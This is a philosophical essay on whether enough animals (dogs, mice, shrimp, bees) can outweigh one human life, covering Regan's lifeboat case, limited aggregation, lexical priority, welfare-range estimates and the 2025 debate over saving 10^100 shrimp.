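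### A million dogs

Kary (2020), in *Regan's Lifeboat Case and the Additive Assumption*, proposes another way to defend saving the human rather than any number of dogs. Most of Regan's critics assume that the value of a million dogs' experiences is the sum of the values of each dog's. Kary denies that a whole is always worth the sum of its parts. He argues that dogs' experiences may be too much alike for their values to add up, while one human's experiences are varied enough to be worth more than those of any number of dogs.

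Suppose, using the invented figures, that the human's lost experiences are worth 40, the first dog's are worth 2.4, and each further dog adds half as much as the one before (1.2, then 0.6, then 0.3). However many dogs there are, their total never reaches 4.8, so they never outweigh the human. For this to work, the value each further dog adds has to keep shrinking toward zero, and quickly. If each one instead added a constant 0.0001, a million of them would add about 100, and the dogs would outweigh the human.

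Kary had already considered and rejected the idea in his doctoral dissertation, *Direct Moral Standing and Regan's Lifeboat Cases* (2018). He wrote that dogs' experiences seem diverse enough to keep adding value, especially when different dogs have them. He defended the proposal in 2020 but rejected it again in *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024), where he calls it "Kary's solution" and finds it more plausible than Regan's own answer but unconvincing.

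He was right to abandon it. A drowning dog loses its own walks, and it doesn't lose any less because another dog has enjoyed similar ones. The proposal also has the strange implication that a thousand monks who lived by the same timetable in the same monastery might count for little more than one. Even if it worked, it would defend Regan's answer but not his theory, since it lets us combine the value of different individuals' experiences and compare the totals.

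The dissertation concludes that Regan is wrong about the million dogs. Kary thinks that humans have significantly more inherent value than dogs, and that human experiences are worth significantly more, but not immeasurably more. On that view, a large enough number of dogs can outweigh a human, and a million is large enough.

Regan escapes the critics' reductio. He never held that a human's life and a dog's are equally valuable, and his principles don't require us to let a human drown to save two dogs or to toss a coin when there is one. He also doesn't contradict himself, because individuals with equal rights can have different amounts to lose. But he escapes by accepting that we should drown a million dogs to save one human, which Singer calls "extraordinary" and *Regan Answered* lists among the "horrors of non-consequentialism". Critics who would save the human however many animals were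 in the water can hardly object, but people who think a million dogs must matter more than any one individual will find this as absurd as the conclusion Regan avoided.

The worse-off principle also applies when there are no humans in the boat. If a chimpanzee would lose more by dying than a dog would, the principle implies that we ought to throw a million dogs overboard to save one chimpanzee. If one dog has ten years left and a million others have five each, it implies that we ought to save the one dog. Someone who accepts Regan's answer when the survivor is human may well reject it here, although the reasoning is the same. If so, she was probably never relying on the worse-off principle, and would save the human because he is human.

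## Whether enough animals can outweigh one human

Regan would throw a million dogs overboard to save one human because he compares losses one individual at a time and never adds up the dogs' losses. We do add up losses in ordinary rescues. When two ships are sinking and a lifeboat crew can reach only one, most of us want the crew to go to the ship with more people aboard. But adding up losses can also seem monstrous, even when no animals are involved.

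In the best-known example, from *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) imagines a vast number of people whose fairly minor headaches will last another hour unless an innocent person dies. A consequentialist who thinks that headaches add up has to say that some finite number of them would justify killing the innocent person. This conclusion appalls many people, but Norcross, a utilitarian, accepts it, mainly because he thinks a chain of small steps connects death to headaches.

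Some of them may object only to the killing, so suppose nobody has to kill. A pilot can deliver either the drug that will save one dying patient or a cargo of aspirin. On the same invented figures, the patient stands to lose 40 years at quality 1. If a headache removes a tenth of the value of an hour, about 3.5 million headaches add up to the same loss. Addition and Action then imply that the pilot should take the aspirin to a city of four million people with headaches and let the patient die.

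The American philosopher John Taurek rejected Addition. He argued in 1977 that numbers don't count even when everyone would lose the same. If a drug could save either one person or five others, he would toss a coin, because no one would lose more than his own life. A believer in Equal Value who followed Taurek would toss a coin between the human and the two mice, and would do the same if there were two million mice.

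*The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (Lohmar 2025) repeats an objection to this view that goes back to Derek Parfit. If numbers never matter, and we should save a life rather than prevent one case of permanent paralysis, then we should also save the life rather than prevent a billion cases.

### Three rules

Most of the dispute is therefore about rules that let numbers count for something:

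- Full addition: add up the losses on each side and prevent the greater total.
- Limited aggregation: add up the losses, but ignore any that are too small to be relevant to the larger loss on the other side.
- Lexical priority: prevent the higher kind of loss first, however many losses of the lower kind this allows. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

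The table applies the three rules to a choice between one human life and other losses. The human loses 40, someone who becomes paralysed loses 10, a dog loses 2.4, a mouse loses 0.1, and someone with a headache loses about 0.00001. Under limited aggregation, a loss is relevant if it is at least a hundredth as large as the human's. Under lexical priority, a human life comes above everything else. All these figures are invented.

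| One human life, or... | Total loss | Full addition | Limited aggregation | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dog | 2.4 | Human | Human | Human |
| 17 dogs | 40.8 | Dogs | Dogs | Human |
| 1,000 cases of paralysis | 10,000 | Paralysis | Paralysis | Human |
| 1,000 mice | 100 | Mice | Human | Human |
| 1 billion headaches | about 11,400 | Headaches | Human | Human |

Only lexical priority yields Verdict in every row with animals. But it also requires us to save one life rather than prevent a thousand cases of paralysis, or a billion. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. A defender could put paralysis on the higher level too, but would then have to prevent one case of paralysis rather than any number of slightly lesser injuries. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*,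 defends a narrower claim, that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life, and bases it on an account of what makes a human life go well.

The main attraction of limited aggregation is that it matches what most people say about humans. Its results for animals depend heavily on how large a loss must be, compared with the human's, to be relevant. If it had to be at least a tenth as large, the dogs' losses would be excluded along with the mice's, and no number of dogs could outweigh one human.

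Limited aggregation does not help someone who accepts Equal Value. If a mouse's life is worth as much as a human's, the mouse's loss is relevant, and two mice outweigh one human just as they do under full addition. The view can protect the human only if he has much more to lose than each mouse does.

A critic of addition might say that the two sides are incomparable, as Edwards says about the inherent worth of a person and a dog. Norcross considers this reply in the case of headaches and shows why it fails. Suppose that neither outcome is better and that they aren't equally good. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, both options are wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, both are allowed. Neither rule requires us to save the human while permitting us to let the dogs drown.

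### Wild animals and laboratories

Philosophers developed limited aggregation for conflicts between humans. In *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, Eggel and Martin extend it to conflicts between people and wild animals. They assume that animals count for less than humans, largely because they want wildlife managers to accept the theory. They divide interests into trivial and non-trivial ones, and add up only interests of the same sort.

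A farmer may chase wild piglets out of the crops he lives on, however many are playing there, because their play is trivial compared with his livelihood. Likewise, people may not hunt foxes for fun, however many of them enjoy it. Numbers begin to matter when the interests on both sides are of the same sort. A handful of hikers might have to reconsider a walk that would frighten hundreds or thousands of animals. When a disease threatens the lives of both humans and animals, Eggel and Martin would usually put the humans first if there were eight humans to ten animals, but not if there were a thousand animals to each human.

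In 2020, millions of mink on fur farms were culled because they could catch the coronavirus and might spread it to people. If one human life counts as much as a thousand mink lives, killing a million mink would be wrong if it saved fewer than a thousand people. Eggel and Martin offer this ratio only as an illustration and admit that nobody has yet worked out exact figures. Comparing only the number of lives can also mislead, because the fur trade would soon have killed the mink anyway, so each had much less to lose than a wild mink.

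The rule also applies to animal experiments. Eggel and Martin (2022), in *Limited aggregation and zoonotic disease outbreaks*, point out that an experiment may use hundreds or thousands of animals when nobody knows how many people will benefit, and that fewer people may benefit than animals were used. A laboratory would have to weigh how many animals suffer, and how badly, against how many patients gain, and how much. The rule also seems to imply that no number of people who wanted a slightly better shampoo could justify blinding a rabbit, whereas full addition would allow it if enough people bought the shampoo.

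Eggel and Martin deny that insects would win every conflict by sheer numbers, partly because they would give an insect's interests a very low value, and partly because someone would first have to show that those interests are relevant to a human's at all. Showing this requires some idea of how much an insect can gain or lose.

### Estimating welfare ranges

The most ambitious attempt to find out comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that published estimates of the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species in January 2023. A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can fare. Rethink Priorities measures this at a given moment and sets the human range at 1. Roughly, an animal with a range of 0.5 has best and worst experiences half as intense as ours.

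Nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pleasure directly, so the researchers searched the scientific literature for about a hundred traits that might accompany more intense feelings, such as the ability to drop a learned response when it is no longer rewarded. They combined the results in several models and then reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the species isn't sentient.

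The project's later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (Fischer, 2024), revises the figures and describes its results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". The table gives the original and revised figures for six kinds of animal.

| Animal | 2023 median | 2023 range (5th to 95th percentile) | Mean in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.40 |
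| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.073 |

The estimates are very uncertain. In 2023 the plausible range for shrimp ran from zero to above the human value, and the book's figure is almost nine times the earlier median. Rethink Priorities calls the 2023 numbers "placeholders", though it thinks they are the best available. It also admits that some look wrong. For example, bees came out slightly ahead of salmon, which the researchers found implausible but had no principled way to correct.

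The figures also rest on contested philosophical assumptions. One is hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. If friendship or knowledge is good for us apart from how it feels, animals should score lower, though Rethink Priorities thinks that dropping hedonism would cut its estimates by about two thirds and not much more. Another is unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Shelly Kagan rejects it and would reduce the numbers again because he thinks animals have a lower moral status.

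The number of chickens needed to outweigh one human depends on how long each would live as well as on the chickens' welfare range. Suppose that a human with 40 good years left and some chickens with eight good years left each are in the water. At the 2023 median welfare range of 0.332, each chicken stands to lose the equivalent of about 2.7 good human years. Under full addition it therefore takes 16 chickens to outweigh the human, rather than the three or so that the welfare range alone might suggest. At the 95th percentile it takes 6, and at the 5th it takes 2,501, so these estimates do not settle the number.

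### The rebugnant conclusion

The uncertainty about shrimp matters less than one might expect because there are so many of them. Faunalytics' *Three Numbers That Make The Case For Shrimp Welfare* cites a Rethink Priorities estimate that people slaughter about 440 billion farmed shrimp a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a better method of slaughter would spare each of them an hour of the worst suffering a shrimp can feel. At the 2023 median, this would be equivalent to sparing humans 13.6 billion hours of their worst suffering, or about 1.6 million years. If we also assume that the good and bad halves of each range are the same size, it would be equivalent to saving about 39,000 people with 40 good years left. Under full addition, someone who had to choose between reforming slaughter for a year and saving 38,000 such people should choose the reform.

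If the true range were one hundredth of the median, the reform would still outweigh the lives of more than 300 people. The result holds unless shrimp feel nothing or almost nothing.

The American philosopher Jeff Sebo calls the general pattern the "rebugnant conclusion", and Sebo (2023), *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, discusses it for insects, microbes and AI systems. In an extract from his book *The Moral Circle* that Lit Hub published in 2025, he explains it with an animal rescue centre that can treat either ten injured elephants or ten million injured ants. There are a million ants for each elephant, so the ants have more at stake overall if each ant has more than a millionth as much to lose as an elephant.

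The name is a pun on Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which says that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people. In Sebo's version, the people in the huge population do nothing but listen to Muzak and eat potatoes. The two conclusions use the same arithmetic, but we could consistently reject Parfit's and accept Sebo's, because Parfit's compares people who might come into existence, and one can doubt that creating someone benefits them, whereas the ants already exist and are injured.

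Sebo doesn't say whether we should accept the rebugnant conclusion, but he gives two reasons to be cautious about rejecting it. First, every moral theory has some implausible implications, so a single one isn't enough to refute a theory. Second, our reactions may reflect self-interest, a lack of empathy for small animals and an inability to imagine large numbers. Self-interest can't explain why people would choose the elephants, since no human gains from that choice. Our inability to imagine large numbers is a better explanation, because most of us feel much the same about ten million injured ants as about ten billion.

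Others may think the reaction is sound and the principles are wrong. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) accept that, given recent developments in animal science and computer engineering, certain ethical principles imply that humanity deserves "radical deprioritization" in favour of such beings. They note that people might find this absurd enough to reject any principle that seems to require it.

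### Benefits too small to count

A less drastic response is to treat the shrimp as we treated the headaches. Lohmar sets out the best form of this argument before rejecting it. He is concerned with low-welfare species, whose members can gain or lose only a minute fraction of what we can over a whole life. Less than a thousandth would qualify. On the 2023 medians, a shrimp that can live for one year qualifies, with about 0.04 per cent of the lifetime range of a human who can live for 80. A chicken that can live for eight years has about 3 per cent, which is too much to qualify.

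The most we can do for a shrimp is to raise it from the bottom of its range to the top, and even that is tiny compared with saving a human life. A premise Lohmar calls Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits says that no number of benefits can outweigh a benefit to someone else if each of them is tiny by comparison. Together, these claims imply that no number of shrimp can outweigh one human, whatever we do for them. The premise explains why the pilot should leave the aspirin behind, but it still allows preventing enough cases of paralysis to outweigh saving a life, because preventing paralysis isn't a tiny benefit.

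Lohmar tests the premise by imagining a species whose welfare range is so large that ours is tiny in comparison, perhaps because its members live much longer or feel much more intensely. Our health, freedom and lives would be as minor to them as headaches are to us. If tiny benefits never count, we should save one of these beings rather than any number of humans.

The example resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets more welfare out of each resource than all of us together would. To maximise welfare, a utilitarian apparently has to give it everything, and many people regard that as an objection to utilitarianism. Lohmar thinks they may be wrong, since the monster gains more than we lose. To make his own case easier to judge, he supposes that we can benefit the high-welfare being a million times as much as any human, but that the same resources could benefit a billion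 humans as much as possible. The humans would then gain a thousand times as much in total as the being would. Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits still implies that we should help the being, and here even a utilitarian would object.

This seems a strong argument against anyone who puts humans above shrimp *because* the shrimp's benefits are comparatively tiny. It has less force against Kieran Setiya's humanism. If we owe humans priority because they are human, we need not defer to beings that can gain more than we can, just as we need not defer to shrimp for being numerous. But humanists still face the difficulty of defending a preference for their own species.

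Someone who still wants to rely on the size of a benefit could appeal to a fixed threshold. Saving a human life would be above it, so enough human lives could outweigh the life of a high-welfare being, but nothing we can do for a shrimp would reach it. Lohmar finds this suspiciously convenient, because we would be putting the threshold where it suits us. Members of the high-welfare species would presumably put it above anything that humans can gain. A threshold based on capacities, like the one in Jeff McMahan's two-tiered account of killing, might look less arbitrary, but it would need a separate defence.

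Another reply is that some human goods are infinitely greater than anything a shrimp can have, while the goods of the high-welfare species are only finitely greater than ours. Lohmar notes that this would suit believers in lexical priority, such as Dorsey, but asks whether they would still accept such priority if the high-welfare species had goods lexically superior to all of ours. I doubt that many of us would agree to give that species absolute priority.

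### Fairness and empathy

Lohmar also gives two direct arguments that enough benefits for a low-welfare species can outweigh a human life. One appeals to fairness. We can almost always use money to save human lives, for instance by giving it to an effective charity. So if a human life takes priority over any number of bees, we should never spend anything on bees, however much good it would do them. We probably shouldn't even take a minute to let a bee out of the room, because enough saved minutes would add up to something that could help a human. Lohmar calls this an extreme form of discrimination. He compares it to saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people on the grounds that their lives contain less welfare, which would obviously be unfair.

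People who doubt that we owe bees fairness at all won't accept the comparison. Even those who accept it could draw a weaker conclusion. A government that always puts emergency medicine before music would be making a mistake, but it could correct this by setting aside some money for music, without holding that enough concerts outweigh a life. Similarly, we could reserve a small share of our time and money for animals and still save the human in every direct choice. So fairness over a lifetime of decisions may not settle whether to save one drowning human or a billion drowning bees.

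The argument from empathy starts from the animal's point of view. A bee's life may be a tiny fraction as long as ours, but it is all the bee has. Its greatest joy may be faint by our standards and still be the best experience of its life. The bee probably can't think about any of this, so Lohmar asks what perspective would be appropriate for a being with so little to gain. He concludes that it would be arrogant, and perhaps disrespectful, to treat its greatest goods as irrelevant whenever our own are at stake.

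This sounds like Paul Taylor's claim that we mustn't judge other organisms by human standards, but Lohmar draws a much weaker conclusion. He accepts that a human life contains vastly more welfare than a bee's and that this matters morally. He claims only that the bee's life should count in the comparison. A headache shouldn't count, because the person who has it can see for himself that it is minor compared with the rest of his life.

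That contrast is the best part of the argument, but a critic would challenge it. Something that is a large part of a life matters a lot to the one living it, but it may not matter to everyone else in the same proportion. A lost balloon may be the worst thing in a toddler's life, and we comfort him, but we don't weigh the balloon against someone's leg. Lohmar could answer that the toddler, unlike the bee, is capable of much greater losses. He says that neither the argument from fairness nor the one from empathy is conclusive.

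### Large for whom?

Both arguments suggest that we should measure a benefit relative to the recipient's welfare range. Lohmar means the individual's range, not its species'. If an irreversible illness leaves a human with an extremely small capacity for welfare, curing his headaches might be one of the best things anyone could do for him. If so, curing them would count even when another person's life was at stake.

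But the size of a harm relative to the victim's life can't be the only test. Suppose that curing one human headache does as much good as saving one bee. The headache is trivial compared with the range of a human life, while the bee would lose its whole life. If we looked only at relative size, we should save the bee rather than cure any number of headaches. Lohmar thinks we should obviously spare every human a headache instead.

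He therefore combines the tests. One benefit is relevant to another if it is large enough compared with the other, either in absolute size or as a share of its recipient's range. Suppose a cured headache and a bee's life are each worth 1, a human life 1 million, and the life of a high-welfare being 1 trillion. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each life is worth the whole of its owner's range and that "large enough" means at least a hundredth as large. These figures are mine, not Lohmar's.

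| Many of these | Against one of these | Absolute size | Relative size | Relevant? | How many outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headaches | Human life | 1 millionth | 1 millionth | No | No number |
| Headaches | Bee's life | Equal | 1 millionth | Yes | 2 |
| Human lives | High-welfare life | 1 millionth | Equal | Yes | 1,000,001 |
| Bees' lives | Human life | 1 millionth | Equal | Yes | 1,000,001 |

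The last column assumes that we add up absolute sizes once a benefit is relevant. Lohmar doesn't commit to that, and someone who thinks that bees have a lower moral status could require many more of them. But as long as the number is finite, his rule implies that enough bees would outweigh the human. It lets bees count against the human, which the ordinary version of limited aggregation doesn't, and it still keeps headaches from outweighing lives.

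### Going round in circles

The results in the table form a cycle. Three million headaches outweigh two million bees, and two million bees outweigh one human, yet one human outweighs any number of headaches. So for each of the three options, the rule ranks another above it.

This problem affects limited aggregation in general, not just cases involving bees. Eggel and Martin illustrate it with human injuries. It seems better to prevent a thousand broken legs than one case of paralysis, and better to prevent a million migraines than a thousand broken legs. But if migraines are too minor to be relevant to paralysis, it is better to prevent the one case of paralysis than the million migraines. Together, these judgments violate transitivity, the principle that when one outcome is better than a second, it is also better than everything the second is better than.

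Eggel and Martin favour a reply from David Lefkowitz. He groups harms into overlapping "orbits" and allows us to add up only harms that share an orbit. Paralysis shares an orbit with broken legs, and broken legs share one with migraines, but paralysis and migraines do not share one. Lefkowitz accepts that transitivity fails across orbits. His account describes our judgements neatly, but it doesn't tell us what to do when all three harms are at stake at once.

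Norcross imagines a driver who can send a trolley down any of three tracks. On the first it will kill one person, on the second it will break a million people's legs, and on the third it will give ten billion people mild headaches. If each outcome is better than one of the others and worse than the remaining one, the driver could have done better whatever he chooses. Norcross finds the transitivity of "better than" far more plausible than the claim that no number of headaches can be as bad as a death, so he rejects that claim.

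A defender of limited aggregation could say instead that the most serious harm at stake determines which other harms count. Suppose that a rescuer can either save one human, save two million bees or cure three million headaches. While the human's life is at stake, the headaches do not count and the bees outweigh the human, so she should save the bees. Suppose that the human then swims ashore before she acts. No human life is at stake any longer, so the headaches count again, and she should cure them instead. What she should do has changed, even though she was not going to save the human anyway and his escape makes no difference to the bees or the people with headaches.

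## Arguments against refusing every trade

Faced with puzzles like these, many people would save one human over any number of animals, and they think any other answer is absurd. Refusing every trade also has strange implications, so defenders of animals can use a reductio against it.

The best-known dispute about this began on X on 19 July 2025. According to Know Your Meme's *Yes, You Should Save 10^100 Shrimp* (2025), Flo Bacus, a doctoral student and self-described Kantian, asked readers whether they would rather save a stranger's life or spare 10^100 shrimp ten minutes of unbearable torture each. That is far more shrimp than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most people who replied chose the human. The next day Bacus posted *Yes, you should save 10^100 shrimp instead of one human* (2025), and her announcement drew more than three million views in two days.

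Bacus stipulates that the shrimp are sentient and says that her argument has nothing to do with shrimp welfare in practice. When she replaced the shrimp with cats in another poll, most voters saved the cats. This suggests that some of the resistance was to shrimp in particular, rather than to ever putting animals ahead of a human. The case tests whether any number of animals can have more at stake than one human. It doesn't test Equal Value, because it compares a death with torture.

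### Driving for sweets

Bacus argues roughly as follows:

1. We may drive to a shop for sweets, even though there is a minuscule risk that someone will die as a result.
2. We ought to give up the sweets if that would spare 10^10 (ten billion) shrimp from torture.
3. If one thing is better than a probability *p* of another, then something 1/*p* times as good is better than the other for certain.
4. Therefore, sparing some finite number of shrimp is better than saving a human life.

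She estimates that about one person dies for every 10^8 miles driven in the United States. In case this is wrong, she divides the risk by a trillion, and then three more times by ten billion, partly to count only babies, who never chose to be in a car. This leaves a risk of 1 in 10^50 per mile. If sparing ten billion shrimp is worth that risk, then sparing 10^50 times as many, or 10^60, is worth one certain death. The number in her poll is 10^40 times larger than that.

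Norcross (1998) used a similar argument about headaches in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since we would expect five of them to die. It is also better that they each run this risk than that they all have a moderate headache for a day. So it is better that one person die than that five million people have day-long headaches.

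Bacus moves rather quickly from what we may do to what is better. Perhaps we may drive for sweets because morality lets us indulge ourselves a little, not because sweets are worth the risk. But her argument doesn't depend on that example. She also imagines a button a few miles away that will spare the ten billion shrimp, and she thinks we ought to drive there and press it, which a permission to indulge ourselves wouldn't explain.

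Critics can reply that accepting a risk differs from choosing a certain death. *Shrimp Ethics* (2025), a blog post, argues that intentional harm violates someone's agency, while the diluted risks of normal activities involve no such intention. That is true, but nobody in Bacus's poll intends harm either, since whoever spares the shrimp only lets a stranger die. If anything, the driver's position is worse, because if she fatally hits someone, she has killed him rather than let him die.

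It might still matter whether a death is certain, so Bacus imagines an immortal driver in a world that always stays much like the United States of 2010. Once every eon, he can save ten billion shrimp from torture by driving to the button. Each trip seems right. But if each trip is a mile long, then after 10^51 trips we would expect him to have caused ten deaths, and the chance that he has caused none is about 1 in 22,000. One could object that he never decides to cause a death and only makes many separately justifiable decisions. Bacus answers that the driver could program a robot butler to make all the trips. That single decision would make a death virtually certain, yet it seems no worse than driving himself.

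A stronger objection is that we tolerate traffic partly because nearly everyone it endangers also benefits from it, whereas the stranger in the poll would bear all the harm and gain nothing. But the people on the road to the button gain nothing from saving the shrimp, and it still seems right to drive there. Anyone who agrees must either find another difference between the driver and the rescuer or accept that enough shrimp outweigh a life.

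### A life in milliseconds

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog came to Bacus's defence in *It’s Better To Save Infinite Shrimp From Torture* (2025). One of his arguments starts from the observation that nobody ever saves a life, but only extends it:

1. Saving a 40-year-old who then lives to 90 extends her life by 50 years, or about 1.58 trillion milliseconds.
2. Sparing Graham's number of shrimp from torture is better than extending her life by one millisecond.
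3. This is true however many other shrimp we spare and however many other milliseconds we give her.
4. Therefore, sparing 1.58 trillion times Graham's number of shrimp is better than saving her life.

Graham's number is finite, but it has too many digits to write out, even with one on every atom in the universe. He imagines 1.58 trillion keyboards, each with one button that spares Graham's number of shrimp and another that adds a millisecond to the woman's life. He argues that we should press the shrimp button at each keyboard. If we do, she dies now instead of living about 50 more years.

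The third premise is the obvious one to attack. A millisecond on its own is worth almost nothing, but enough of them give someone time to raise a child or write a book. Dorsey relies on this kind of value when he defends lives over headaches. Schönherr (2017) explains in *Still Lives for Headaches* that Dorsey gives priority to the major projects and relationships that shape a life, not to its length. Dorsey therefore avoids saying that any extension of a life, however short, is better than letting someone see the Northern Lights, a view that the philosopher James Griffin thought absurd. Someone who agrees with Dorsey can accept that one millisecond doesn't outweigh the shrimp and still insist that 50 years do.

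But suppose we add the milliseconds of the woman's life one at a time. Enough shrimp outweigh one millisecond, but supposedly no number of shrimp outweighs 1.58 trillion milliseconds. So some single millisecond must turn an amount of life that enough shrimp can outweigh into one that no number can. Even if she finishes her book in that millisecond, it is hard to believe that it matters so much.

Dorsey's defenders might blame vagueness, since there is no precise moment at which a life project succeeds or fails. Schönherr replies that the view goes wrong in clear cases too. He imagines Bob, whose life project is to play the trombone. Either the noise will give Bob headaches and he will have to take up the flute, his second choice, or a million people will have serious migraines for a month but keep their life plans. Dorsey's view seems to imply that we should protect Bob's trombone playing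 rather than prevent the migraines. Shrimp presumably have no life projects, so if we extended the view to them, Bob's trombone playing would also come before preventing any amount of torture for shrimp.

The keyboards may instead be like a case of Warren Quinn's that Norcross discusses. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings, which delivers electric current in steps too small for him to feel. He gets $10,000 for each setting he moves up. Each step seems worth taking, but at the top he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to zero. Each press of a shrimp button might likewise be a good exchange, though the whole series is terrible. Norcross answers that the man is screaming at the top and not at the bottom, so some steps must make him worse off, even if he can't tell which. Similarly, if losing 50 years is a great loss, losing some of the milliseconds must be a loss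 too. If sparing a finite number of shrimp makes up for each such loss, sparing a finite number makes up for all of them, provided that the value of sparing shrimp adds up.

### The chain of ancestors

Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to evolution:

1. An unbroken line of parents and children connects us to conscious creatures that mattered about as much as shrimp do.
2. Nowhere in that line is sparing one creature from torture better than sparing any number of creatures in the generation before it.
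3. Betterness is transitive, so a series of improvements always ends somewhere better than it began.
4. Therefore, sparing some number of shrimp-like creatures from torture is better than sparing one human.

He suggests that sparing a thousand people in our parents' generation from torture would be better than sparing one of us, that sparing a million in our grandparents' would be better still, and so on for a billion generations. The final number is a 1 followed by about three billion zeros, which is far larger than 10^100. A thousand is far more than we need at each step, since our parents presumably matter as much as we do, but we can't work out from the argument alone how much smaller the number could be. The argument also compares only torture with torture, so to reach a conclusion about saving a human from death, we have to add that sparing enough humans from torture is better than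 saving one from death, which few people would deny.

Someone could reject transitivity, the third premise, as some defenders of limited aggregation do. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, objects that such a person can be exploited. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she will pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. She then has B again and is three pence poorer. She could refuse one of the trades because of those she has already made or expects to make, but he finds it hard to believe that the merits of swapping A for C depend on how she got A.

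He also cites Theron Pummer's argument that giving up transitivity isn't enough. Enough members of our parents' generation would outweigh one of us, while supposedly no number of our shrimp-like ancestors would. So somewhere in our ancestry there is a generation whose members can outweigh a human if there are enough of them, though no number of their parents could. It is hard to see what change between parent and child could make that difference.

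But Bentham's Bulldog himself accepts one enormous change between parent and child. To keep the argument from extending to bacteria, he says that there was a first conscious organism and that it "mattered infinitely more than the one before". If that jump was possible, another could have come later, when the first creature capable of self-awareness or moral reasoning was born. He could reply that the first conscious organism mattered infinitely more only in the sense that any positive number is infinitely many times zero. Its parent felt nothing, so nobody could torture it. A later jump would separate two creatures that can both suffer, which is much harder to accept.

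The reply is good if consciousness appeared all at once. But if it emerged by degrees, there may have been no first conscious organism, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. Bentham's Bulldog can't easily accept this, because he denies in his 2026 post that it can be vague whether something is infinitely bad, or even whether it is bad at all. He therefore needs a sharp line where consciousness begins, so critics may feel entitled to posit a sharp line too.

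### Two permissible acts

The American philosopher Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, doesn't mention shrimp. He criticises every form of lexical priority, from absolute bans on punishing the innocent to the theory that intellectual pleasures are better than any amount of sensory ones. All these views have to say what we should do when we might violate the weightier reason but can't be sure. Bentham's Bulldog applied the argument to shrimp, and it then runs like this:

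1. Suppose that saving a human for certain takes priority over sparing any number of shrimp.
2. Then either every chance of saving a human takes priority, or only certainty does, or every chance above some threshold does.
3. If every chance does, we should never drive to the button.
4. If only certainty does, the priority is pointless, because almost nothing is certain.
5. If there is a threshold, there are pairs of acts that are each permissible whether or not we do the other, but wrong together.
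6. But if two acts are each permissible whether or not we do the other, it is permissible to do both.
7. So human lives do not take priority over any number of shrimp.

Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and two acts would each spare 10^100 shrimp but carry an independent 8 per cent risk of a human death. Each act's risk is below the threshold, but if we do both, the chance that at least one person dies is about 15 per cent, which is above it.

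The sixth premise applies only to actions that are each permissible whether or not the other is performed. Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but which explodes if she cuts both. Cutting the red wire is permissible only if she does not cut the blue one, so the case is not a counterexample to the premise. The two shrimp rescues are not connected in this way, since they could take place millions of years apart and endanger different people.

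A defender of the threshold could apply it to the combined risk of everything we do, so that the first act uses up most of the risk we are allowed and the second becomes wrong. Huemer tests this idea on criminal courts. Someone who thinks it is absolutely wrong to punish the innocent would have to close the courts, because even a very cautious system will make a mistake somewhere in millions of trials. If each of us instead counts only the risks we create ourselves, how much proof a juror should demand will depend on how many juries she has already served on.

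The threshold could instead limit the risk to any one person. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants, each of whom faces a risk of only 10 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the soldier should therefore destroy the city rather than shoot the man.

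Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, thinks the critics rely on assumptions about risk that we are free to reject. He agrees that treating a death as infinitely bad doesn't work. If a doctor must choose between three drugs that will kill the patient with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001, all three come out equally bad, because any chance of an infinite loss is itself an infinite loss. But the doctor should obviously choose the safest. Smith suggests scoring outcomes on separate scales for the higher and lower values, and ignoring risks that are small enough. He takes both ideas from Chad Lee-Stronach, who argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that lexical priority can give satisfactory guidance in a risky world.

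Because small risks add up, Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. A fatal crash on a quiet road would be abnormal. A crash on either of two quiet drives is presumably just as abnormal, so if we may ignore the risk of each drive, we may ignore the risk of both. This works for pairs of acts, but it also seems to let the immortal driver ignore a virtually certain death because every crash would be a freak accident. If he may do that for the sake of shrimp, we need to know why a rescuer may not let a stranger die for the sake of the same number of shrimp.

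### A ceiling on the value of shrimp

One reply addresses all four arguments. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's 2025 post asks what follows if he values any number of shrimp at no more than five quality-adjusted years of human life. Sparing more shrimp would then always be better, but the total value would level off below that of five such years. A human who stands to lose 40 good years would outweigh any number of shrimp.

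With such a ceiling, sparing 10^50 times as many shrimp isn't 10^50 times as good, so Bacus can't get from a tiny risk of death to a certain death by multiplying the number of shrimp. In the keyboard case, the first Graham's number of shrimp is worth almost the full five years, and all the rest together are worth almost nothing. We should therefore press the shrimp button once and give the woman all her other milliseconds.

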